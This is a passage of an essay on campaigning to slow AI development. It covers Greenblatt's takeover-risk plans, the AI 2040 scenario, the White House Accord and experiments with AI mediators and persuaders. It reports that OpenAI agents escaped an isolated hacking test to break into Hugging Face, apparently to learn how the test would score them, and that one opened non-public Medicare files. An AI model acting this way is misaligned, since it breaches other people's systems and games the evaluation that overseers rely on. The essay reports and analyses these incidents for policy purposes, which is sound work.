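In Eurajoki, an AI advisor might have helped the municipality most. The companies had engineers, lawyers and a research budget, while the councillors had no experts of their own and, in Kojo's judgement, asked for only moderate compensation. An independent advisor could have checked the safety case for them and explained how much bargaining power their veto gave them. That would have made the procedure fairer, provided the companies had not supplied the advisor. Software that drafts statements for divided groups might also have found wording that some of the seven opponents could accept.

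In 2008 a new Finnish firm, Fennovoima, was planning a reactor and wanted to put its waste in Onkalo as well. Unlike TVO, it had no history in the municipality of Eurajoki for residents to judge it by, and even the best advisors could not have given it one.

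## The 2026 agent incidents and the campaign to slow AI development

The companies in Eurajoki knew whom to persuade, because 27 councillors held a veto that nobody could override. Campaigners who want to slow AI development can't identify the decision-makers so exactly. They need some combination of ministers, legislators, advisers and company heads to act together, and outsiders can't easily tell how close that is to happening. The campaigners got some indication in the summer of 2026, from two incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into other organisations' computer systems.

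### The case for persuasion over research

In July 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, published *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. He thinks people working on AI safety already know of enough measures to remove much of the risk, and that governments and companies don't apply them because few of their leaders believe there is a problem. CeSIA works to persuade officials, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

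As evidence, he cites the ratings group SaferAI, which scored AI companies on how they manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent. A company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would have scored 59 per cent. Anthropic could therefore gain 24 points by copying other companies, but the remaining 41 would require practices that none of them had adopted, some of which may still need research.

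Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels. Someone at Level 0 knows that serious people consider AI a very large danger. Someone at Level 1 is convinced that it could be catastrophic for humanity, someone at Level 2 actively works to prevent that, and someone at Level 3 does so even when it means personal sacrifice or isolation. He estimates that policy depends on the beliefs of between 100 and 1,000 people worldwide. At least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums had not reached Level 0.

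The US Congress is further along. By mid-2026, about 40 of its 535 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or the loss of control over AI, compared with a handful in early 2023. Segerie places most of those statements at Level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at Level 3. He also says that the number doubles about every 5.5 months, which can't be true of the whole period. If the handful was five people, Congress needed three doublings in about 41 months:

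$$\frac{41}{\log_2(40/5)} \approx 14\ \text{months per doubling}$$

The faster rate may describe a recent period. At that rate, a majority of Congress would have spoken about the subject within 15 months. At the slower rate, it would take just over three years. Such growth always flattens eventually, and mentioning the subject once is a much smaller step for a member than voting for legislation.

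CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then used Claude to search by meaning instead of by keyword, and found that about 7 per cent of the submissions mentioned some kind of loss of control. Segerie amended the essay, but pointed out that only around ten submissions mentioned extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

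Segerie blames the way his own field spends its time. An advocacy group estimates that American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Companies, meanwhile, accounted for 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while civil society accounted for 12. Segerie adds that one conversation achieves almost nothing, a view that studies of doorstep persuasion support, and that officials therefore have to hear the same message from several independent people. He complains that funders treat this repetition as waste.

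### What an agreement might be worth

To show what political will could achieve, Segerie uses estimates from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not share their developers' aims. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, each needing less political will than the one before.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
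|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, under a strong international agreement | About ten years |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Whatever the team can get done as the company races |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. Segerie thinks today's world is roughly Plan D, so by those estimates an agreement would have cut the risk by 84 per cent. Greenblatt has since become more pessimistic. His 2026 figures put the risk under Plan A at about 19 per cent, which reduces the cut to 58 per cent. He thinks a near-ideal version of the plan would roughly halve the remaining risk. In a comment on Segerie's essay, he said the benefit depends heavily on how well governments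 implement the plan and how focused the political will behind it is.

In the latest estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A reduces risk by 26 percentage points, down from 38. In the 2025 estimates, moving from Plan E to Plan D reduces it by 30. Greenblatt changed some definitions between the two sets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that about ten determined people inside a company could matter as much as a treaty. Greenblatt concluded in 2025 that most effort should go into Plans C and D, which depend on the staff and leaders of AI companies. Segerie uses the same estimates to argue for spending more time with ministers. Both could be right if ministers can sometimes be persuaded, but a person choosing a job has to guess which group is easier to persuade.

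### A plan that needs Beijing by 2029

Also in July, the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how Plan A might go. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if governments didn't intervene, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

Their deal would start with a temporary shutdown. The governments would then let AI improve mainly through more chips, which inspectors can count, and hold back the invention of better algorithms. Companies would have to publish their research, so that nobody would gain much by investing in it, though one of the plan's designers has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. Researchers would use the extra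 years to make AI safe before it became too capable to control.

All of this depends on a joint regulatory regime, as a contributor to the scenario writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Segerie notes that none of it works unless the United States and China reach agreement by 2029. Donald Trump's term ends that January, so a president with no history with Xi Jinping may well have to negotiate the agreement.

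The plan's designers think it is unlikely. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that they individually gave it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and gave the agreement a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2 to 8 per cent chance that a deal happens and then holds for a decade. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. Segerie similarly complains that the plan treats political will as fixed, when campaigners could try to increase it.

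A plan can be valuable even if it is unlikely to succeed. By Greenblatt's revised figures, a campaign that raised the chance of Plan A by one percentage point would lower the chance of a takeover by about a quarter of a point. That would be a large effect for one campaign, if the figures are anywhere near right and an agreement that later collapsed would still have done some good.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that China's leaders would want the deal. The scenario distinguishes the interests of the American president, Congress and company heads, but treats China as a single actor. An agreement could make ordinary Chinese people much richer but reduce the power of Xi and his circle, who would have to sign it. Another participant answered that racing would be worse for them, since China has far fewer advanced chips and would probably lose, after which its leaders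 might lose power or their lives. But he also thought that they did not yet see AI this way. His answer therefore depends on somebody persuading them, which CeSIA's outreach in Paris and Brussels won't do.

A different reader worried about the years after the signing. He imagined an American regulator with 200 staff, a quarter of whom had joined because an offshore computing cluster was harming fish. The regulator would notice a dangerous new technique in India, spend months writing letters, and then have to compete with a war and an environmental conference for the president's attention. Governments have this trouble with every subject. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) lists limited bandwidth, competing demands and outside shocks among the barriers that keep an issue off the agenda. Plan A would require successive governments to stay persuaded for ten years, including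 through uneventful periods.

### When a warning changes policy

An obvious objection to Segerie is that campaigners could wait for a disaster to prompt action. He accepts that aviation rules mostly followed crashes and that nuclear safety rules followed the accident at Three Mile Island. The Moscow hotline also came after the Cuban missile crisis, and took ten weeks to set up.

He answers that a crisis changes policy only where people are ready for it. Drawing on the campaigner Holly Elmore, he says a warning changes someone's mind if it shows them something they already believed would prove AI dangerous, they can recognise this quickly, and it points to an obvious next step. The political scientist John Kingdon made a related argument in the 1980s about what he called windows of opportunity. According to *Bring on the Policy Entrepreneurs* in Issues in Science and Technology, the people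 who used these windows had often championed a particular solution for years before a crisis or an election opened one.

Segerie's main example is Mythos, an Anthropic model that raised alarm about AI-assisted hacking earlier in 2026. It made the ministers' staff he met worry about cyberattacks but not about losing control of AI, and many suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. He told them that the company was good at marketing but that the trend was real, which they could accept from him because he did not work for Anthropic. He also concedes that Mythos and the White House meeting that followed may have done more to raise awareness of cyber risks than all of civil society.

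The argument risks fitting any outcome, since people can be called ready if a warning changes policy and unready if it doesn't. To test it, someone has to say before a warning arrives who is ready. Segerie's essay had more or less done this, and within days of it OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Hugging Face and the Medicare files

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills that should have kept them isolated. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and by 20 July OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible. Investigations by Redwood and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, were published 37 days later, on 26 August. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*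 (Fortune, 2026) covers both. METR concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test would score them.

The second incident took longer to discover and disclose. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

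METR had published measurements of OpenAI's models since GPT-4, most recently of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's staff therefore knew the kind of system involved, and OpenAI knew what sort of report they would write, though this does not prove that the two organisations were close. An organisation without that history would have had to negotiate access and learn how the agents worked during an emergency. Redwood's ties to OpenAI are less clear, so the speed of its report is weaker evidence about the role of relationships.

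In the Australian case, whatever contacts OpenAI had in Canberra did not lead to a prompt warning. But given the dates, a better relationship could have helped only to a limited extent.

| Interval | Shortest possible | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|
| From the agent's access in June to OpenAI's discovery in August | 32 days | 91 days |
| From the discovery to the warning on 10 September | 10 days | 40 days |

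A named official with a telephone number could have shortened only the second interval, and OpenAI may have spent part of that time finding out what the agent had read. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring. The planned incident channel between Washington and Beijing has the same limit, because a government can't report incidents that its companies haven't noticed.

The incidents differed in other ways too. Hugging Face caught the intruders itself and told the public, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to bring in respected outsiders. In Australia, OpenAI knew before the victim did, and a company in that position may be tempted to recheck its findings before telling the victim. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from that of prior relationships. Researchers could learn more by recording when the company knew of each incident, when it told the victim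 and when it let investigators in, and comparing these times for victims who already had a contact at the company and those who didn't.

The political response to the Hugging Face breach fits Segerie's theory fairly well. Kokotajlo had an interpretation ready by the end of July. Part of his interview with 80,000 Hours, dated 27 and 28 July and published as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), treats the break-in as a real-world loss of control. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Hawley had already sponsored a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to make testing of advanced AI compulsory, against the wishes of his own party's administration. Segerie's July essay had listed that bill as evidence of the few Level 3 members of Congress, so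 Hawley was among those Segerie had already called ready.

Trump had the same news as Hawley but was not ready, or not in the intended way. In mid-September, Axios quoted him in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Elmore's third condition may explain part of the difference between the two men, since the break-in did not point to one obvious next step. It could justify compulsory tests, a pause, better isolation of agents or a larger budget for cyber defence.

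### From an open letter to the White House

In July, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from more than a thousand AI company employees, asked for the tools to slow AI deliberately. Some companies endorsed it. On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps: AI companies would admit embedded evaluators (outside experts who work inside a company and check what it is doing), the industry would coordinate how fast it advanced, and governments would cooperate worldwide.

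Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match that commitment and agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. Musk posted "Dario is right", which does not commit his company to any action.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The same week, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States would not put on the brakes.

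| Commitment | Who joined | What it says about speed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, July | Over a thousand employees, with company endorsements | The world needs tools to control the pace |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Altman and Musk expressed support | Companies should coordinate the pace |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Nothing directly |
| White House Accord, September | Six companies and the president | Nothing directly |

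The coalition lost its main demand as it moved from statements to promises. Everyone in the last row could sign the Accord because it left out the part they disagreed about. The Accord may still be useful, since an auditor who already knows a company's systems can respond quickly to the next incident, much as METR did. But even a president who opposes slowing AI development can sign it without changing position.

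Segerie describes the same thing on a smaller scale. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a call for red lines on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared officials would discard it if it named a risk the officials didn't believe in, so it named none, not even cyberattacks. After two weeks of argument, CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own submission. Segerie contrasts this with the International Campaign for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons, in which hundreds of organisations agreed on a single demand, a ban, and repeated it until it was on the agenda.

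AI development did slow somewhat in September, but because of incidents. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. OpenAI did not need a competitor's agreement to pause its own training, but the pause did not bind any competitor either, which is the problem that Amodei's second step was supposed to solve.

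The promises on evaluators are at least easy to check, since they require Anthropic and OpenAI to let outsiders work inside the companies, with access to unreleased models and permission to publish unfavourable findings. For the Accord, each company can name its auditor and say who sits on the committee. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported. An overseer can't enforce a voluntary agreement, but he can ask the companies for this information and publish their answers.

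### How much voters care

Segerie describes a second route to political will, which is to make politicians lose votes if they fail to act. People worry about AI when pollsters ask about it. In YouGov surveys, the share of Americans expecting it to harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and 43 per cent were concerned that it might cause human extinction. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem, only about 1 per cent said AI, and Pew did not include it in a list of 24 national problems in February 2025.

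These polls predate the 2026 incidents, and by July Segerie thought public attention to AI was rising quickly from a very low level. But if nearly half of voters dislike something and only one in a hundred ranks it as the top issue, a senator can safely agree with those who dislike it and still vote with the companies.

People also worry mostly about things other than catastrophe. In a Pew survey from August 2024, 66 per cent were highly concerned about misinformation, 57 per cent about the loss of human connection, 56 per cent about jobs and 55 per cent about bias. One remedy Segerie mentions is to start with a worry people already have, such as unemployment, and talk about catastrophe afterwards. This could attract many supporters, but those who join because of unemployment might be satisfied with a retraining scheme.

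### Bad policy, empty alarm and missing content

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, fears that campaigners will lock in bad rules. He thinks the US government is so incompetent and self-serving that light regulation is safer. Segerie replies that the disagreement depends on the chance of catastrophe, and that if an AI takeover is about 50% likely, doing nothing is much worse than getting some rules wrong.

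That reply holds only for some kinds of bad policy. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing, and *c* the chance that the rules they pass are good ones. Good rules cut the risk by a fraction *g*, bad rules raise it by a fraction *h*, and *K* stands for the other costs of regulation, such as lost growth, on the same scale. Campaigning for rules is worthwhile if

$$r\,\big[c\,g-(1-c)\,h\big] > K$$

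If *c* = 0.5, *g* = 0.3 and *h* = 0.1, the bracket is 0.1. Someone who puts *r* at 45 per cent would then accept other downsides of up to 4.5 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 2 per cent would accept only 0.2. In this case, Segerie is right that the two people differ mainly about *r*. But if bad rules would raise the risk by 40 per cent, the bracket is negative, and a higher *r* makes campaigning worse. Rules could have that effect if, for example, a government handed all advanced AI to a secret military project. Segerie seems to accept this possibility, because he wants to fund research that might show that his strategy does harm.

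In *On Pessimization*, Richard Ngo warns that when campaigners raise the alarm without saying what to do, frightened or excited people decide for themselves how to respond, such as by trying to get ahead of a rival or founding a new laboratory, as happened with OpenAI. Segerie partly agrees, but says campaigners now have clear requests to make, including support for enforcing the European Union's code of practice for AI companies and some American state laws.

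Trump's behaviour suggests that Ngo's worry still applies. The president talks about superintelligence more readily than most heads of government and insisted on the term in his dealings with China. He is probably at least at Level 0 on Segerie's scale, but he has concluded that the United States must not slow down. The scale measures belief in a danger, and people who share that belief can want opposite policies.

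The campaigners also agree less on what to ask for than Segerie's reply implies. *AI 2040* would require companies to publish their algorithms. A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan wanted to make it a crime for researchers to share them, because he thought publication would soon put superintelligence within reach of people with modest hardware. Another wanted governments to destroy the chip factories, and a third wanted to stop general AI research as soon as possible instead of letting it approach human level first. All of them want to slow AI down, but before making a joint request to government they would have to settle some hard technical questions, such as how much computing power a more efficient algorithm would need.

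A coalition needs analysis as well as goodwill, and some of that analysis already exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty and a plan for introducing it in stages, for use whenever governments become interested. Even Segerie's examples show research helping to persuade people. He shows officials a study of AI models that misbehave in simulated offices, which he calls the best demonstration available. He also says that Ball himself changed minds at a summit in Delhi with a report in hand. Segerie's case is stronger as an argument about the ratio of researchers to advocates, which he would like to be one to one or lower, than as an argument for choosing between them.

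### Staying power, feedback and AI campaigners

Some of these relationships have lasted. METR was already familiar with OpenAI's models when that knowledge was needed. The bill's sponsors, Hawley and Blumenthal, and Bernie Sanders, whom Segerie also mentions, were not up for re-election in November 2026. They hold their Senate seats until at least January 2029, which is just about long enough for Plan A. The organisations around them are more fragile. The Center for AI Policy, one of the few groups that lobbied for AI safety in Washington, failed to get funding, and its staff's contacts did not automatically pass to anyone else.

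Campaigners get more feedback than the scientists who visited Moscow in 1983, such as counts of members of Congress, though it doesn't always measure what matters. One employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded Canadian members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement, and parliamentary hearings followed. But Segerie admits that the effect of most advocacy is impossible to trace, since several groups usually press for the same thing at once. Results are much clearer after a warning such as Mythos, when CeSIA found that it had acted too slowly to take advantage of it. Segerie suggests that campaigners publish specific predictions beforehand, so that officials can see later who was right.

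He expects AI to take over much of the research but not the work of reaching agreement, which he calls a human process. His evidence is that officials already ignore good forecasts from people with strong records. This shows that accuracy is not enough to persuade them, though it doesn't show that an AI could never do so. In the meantime, AI can help campaigners by drafting treaty clauses, preparing a different briefing for each of 1,000 officials and reading 1,534 submissions in an afternoon.

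The same AI help could make one of the campaigners' methods, repetition, less effective. According to Segerie, repetition works because officials hear the same concern from people who reached it independently. Each of those people had to spend time and risk some of their reputation to raise it. If one campaigner with an AI can produce submissions for two hundred organisations, and a company's lobbyists can do the same, officials will have little reason to consider how many submissions they receive. They may listen more to advisers they already know, so advisers would need to have met them before the next incident.

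## Experiments with AI mediators, persuaders and advisors

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether AI can draft statements that divided groups will accept, chair discussions, calm disputes and change people's minds. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether AI could produce agreement, consent or trust at short notice.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to find common ground between people who disagree. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the machine with more than 5,700 people in Britain.

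Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as equally weighted votes to choose the leading drafts. The members then ranked those drafts themselves and privately wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

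To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators had some training and earned a bonus when the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statements to the mediators' 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the criticism stage, so a professional with more time might have beaten the machine. The machine's statements were longer, but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length.

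Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on the smaller side from the share on the larger. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60, and one split evenly scores 0. Discussion through the AI mediator raised the score by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority raises it by 40, so the average gain equals roughly one such move in every five discussions. That is modest, but scores did not change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions.

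The AI may not be the only reason opinions converged, since they converged by a similar amount in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The useful part may have been the procedure, long used by human mediators, of consulting everyone privately and then proposing a text. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

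Speed could matter a great deal in public consultation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a follow-up essay on the machine, describes how American doctors, patients and officials took 20 years to redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys, though people on all sides praised the result. Faster drafting would shorten only part of such a process. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so an AI mediator saves only the mediator's time.

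The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker rose from 39 to 51 per cent, while opinions on Brexit did not move. The assembly heard no expert witnesses, and no decision depended on it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people using their method may also miss the chance to build relationships by meeting in person. Group members dealt with the machine and hardly at all with one another, so they had no more reason to trust each other to keep a promise, even though they ended with a statement most of them could accept.

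### AI in the chair

Other researchers have put AI into live conversations. Some use a task in which each group member knows something the others don't, and the group can find the best option only by pooling what it knows. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups had to choose a city for a sporting event. An AI facilitator increased how much information they shared, mainly by drawing in the least active members. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports that groups with an AI facilitator picked the right candidate 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.6 per cent for groups without one. There were only 46 groups in each condition, so the true benefit could be much smaller or larger.

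Political choices rarely have a right answer, so an experiment with charitable donations may be more relevant. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to help divide $7,200 among nine charities. The groups had five minutes for each discussion. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, perhaps because most groups agreed fairly well without them. Participants still preferred having a facilitator. Many said it included everybody, although members' shares of the conversation did not become more equal.

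The facilitators also changed where the money went. Groups with one kind of facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, although the researchers had not told that facilitator to favour any charity. The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that facilitators' summaries often repeated one member's unusual proposal and so gave it more weight. Participants reported more trust in the process under the conditions where the facilitators influenced the outcome most.

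This makes it hard to tell whether AI mediation is working. The organisers of a real consultation would probably ask participants whether they felt heard and whether they trusted the process. In this experiment, the answers would have wrongly reassured them. The planners in Eurajoki had better information, because a council that objected to their project could vote against it.

AI mediators may be more useful when people are angry. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared AI mediators with inexperienced human ones. The AI reduced negative emotion significantly more and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that it helped people find deals better for both sides was only marginally significant.

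A mediator that suggests trade-offs has to take a more active part, which can make it seem less neutral. Twelve students who tried an AI mediator in *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026) valued its neutrality, but this conflicted with their wish for an AI that would guide and challenge them. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by using AI only before the parties meet. The software interviews them and writes a report for a human mediator, who runs the session. Diplomats could divide the work in a similar way without first agreeing to include an AI in the negotiations themselves.

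### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

During the Gaza war, from April to July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues used AI to look for common ground among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from civil society groups that try to bring the two peoples together (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025). Participants answered questions online and voted on each other's answers. Software picked out the answers with support on every side, and a language model condensed them into a few clear statements for a final vote.

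The project treated Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza as separate groups. It scored each statement by its support in whichever group liked it least:

$$a_{\min}(s) = \min_{G}\, a(s,G)$$

Here *a*(*s*, *G*) is the share of group *G* that agrees with statement *s*. With this score, a large group could not outvote a small one. For example, if all 80 members of one group and 4 of the 20 members of another agree with a statement, it has 84 per cent support overall but scores only 20 per cent.

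The participants did not trust each other enough to begin with a joint discussion, so each group first met separately to say what it would not accept from the other side and what it would not do itself. The Israeli Jews went first, because the organisers thought the more powerful side should take the first step without any reassurance. One of their limits was that nobody should justify the attack of 7 October 2023. A small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewing the results worried that this would rule out talking about its causes. They agreed that explaining what led to the attack is different from justifying it, which means claiming it was morally right. Participants later used that distinction to discuss other painful subjects.

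Representatives of each side also checked the questions, the AI's statements and the results. The final vote used no AI, so that anyone who distrusted the earlier steps could still accept the count. In the joint round, at least 90 per cent of every group supported each of five demands to world leaders. Participants ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first.

Konya and colleagues present this as a case study with no control group, and peacebuilders are far easier to reconcile than their governments. The separate meetings and joint reviews took most of four months, although a language model can produce a set of statements in minutes. The organisers also depended on the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network that had connected these groups long before the attack. The war had badly strained those relationships, but enough survived for people to answer the invitation.

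### Persuasion by text and on the doorstep

Mediators look for a position that people already nearly share, while persuaders try to move people to one chosen in advance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a partner who might be a person or an AI, and rated it again.

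To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's ratings compared with a chat about something unrelated.

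| Persuader | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of *accurate* claims. Participants could barely tell when a partner was giving them false information.

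In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 7 pence.

Face-to-face conversations are a harder standard. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla studied canvassers who talked to voters on their doorsteps in Miami for about ten minutes. The canvassers asked voters to remember being judged for being different and to connect that with the experience of transgender people. The voters became less prejudiced, and the change lasted at least three months. By contrast, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla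 and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that ordinary campaign contact had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans voted for.

These results are hard to compare directly with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who measured opinions about policies rather than prejudice. In their experiments, people who relied on stories and careful listening, much as the Miami canvassers did, were no more persuasive than people who relied on facts. But they were typing to a stranger, which may remove most of what makes the method work.

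Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the AI's effect faded at a steady rate, it halved about every three and a half months. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months.

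Further conversations might restore the effect, though nobody has tested this over months. A temporary effect could help a government win a referendum if it arranged the conversations for the week before, but a nuclear waste store or a treaty on AI needs people to put up with it for decades.

### Persuasion and consent

A person's opinion can still be their own after someone else has changed it. Posiva and its owners spent years trying to win over Eurajoki and had a large financial interest in succeeding. If a town can consent after a company's campaign, it can presumably also consent after its residents talk to an AI.

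The persuasion experiments lack several things that made Eurajoki's agreement look like consent. The councillors knew who was talking to them, whereas participants in the British experiments did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The councillors could also bargain, so both the deal and their views changed. An AI persuader with a fixed target can change only the resident's views, so it might respond to good objections with a better answer or just a longer one, but it would not change the deal.

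*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several critics of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. One argues that a system built to maximise agreement can undermine the independence of the people deliberating. The review concludes that endorsement is not enough and that participants must also be able to trace how the system used their words, dispute this and change it. The machine's criticism round partly meets this requirement. Its first drafts weighted minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revisions after the criticisms gave them somewhat more weight. But participants could not see why one draft was chosen over another.

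Researchers could test how robust such consent is by having an AI persuade someone, then revealing who instructed it, correcting its false claims and letting an equally capable AI argue the other side. If the person still agreed some months later, there would be little reason to treat the agreement differently from any other. The results so far suggest that many people would no longer agree.

If both sides of a dispute have equally persuasive AI, their efforts may partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues note that power could then shift to the companies that supply the models, since they decide which positions a model will argue for. That would be especially awkward for public consent to AI policy, because the companies would be supplying the models used in a debate about the companies themselves.

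### Reluctance to let AI take part

People may refuse to join a process that would have changed their minds. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch told some of 1,850 German respondents that AI would carry out tasks such as moderating in public discussions, and told others that people would. Respondents were less willing to join the discussions with AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a review of AI in public deliberation, notes that sceptics of AI were especially reluctant, but that respondents never saw what the AI could produce.

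In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues gave participants supportive replies written by an AI. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human was responsible for them. A well-worded apology between governments might similarly lose value if everyone assumed that software had written it.

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, asked 572 people to judge decisions made by politicians, by AI, or by both together. Respondents tended to see AI on its own as illegitimate. They rated politicians working with AI about as highly as politicians alone for the fairness of the process and the quality of the results, but lower for giving citizens a say. AI therefore seems to do least to give citizens a say, which is the kind of legitimacy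 Nevada complained of lacking.

Persuasion may be an exception, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. If that is right, an AI could change the minds of people who would refuse to let one run a meeting.

It isn't clear whether this reluctance fades as people use AI more. Participants in the charity experiment tried discussions with and without a facilitator and preferred having one, which suggests that experience helps. But Parisi and colleagues warn that novelty may explain part of this preference. Experience can also put people off. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a game in which participants handed their decisions to automated agents. Afterwards, most said they would prefer to play for themselves, possibly because the agents had left some players much better off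 than others.

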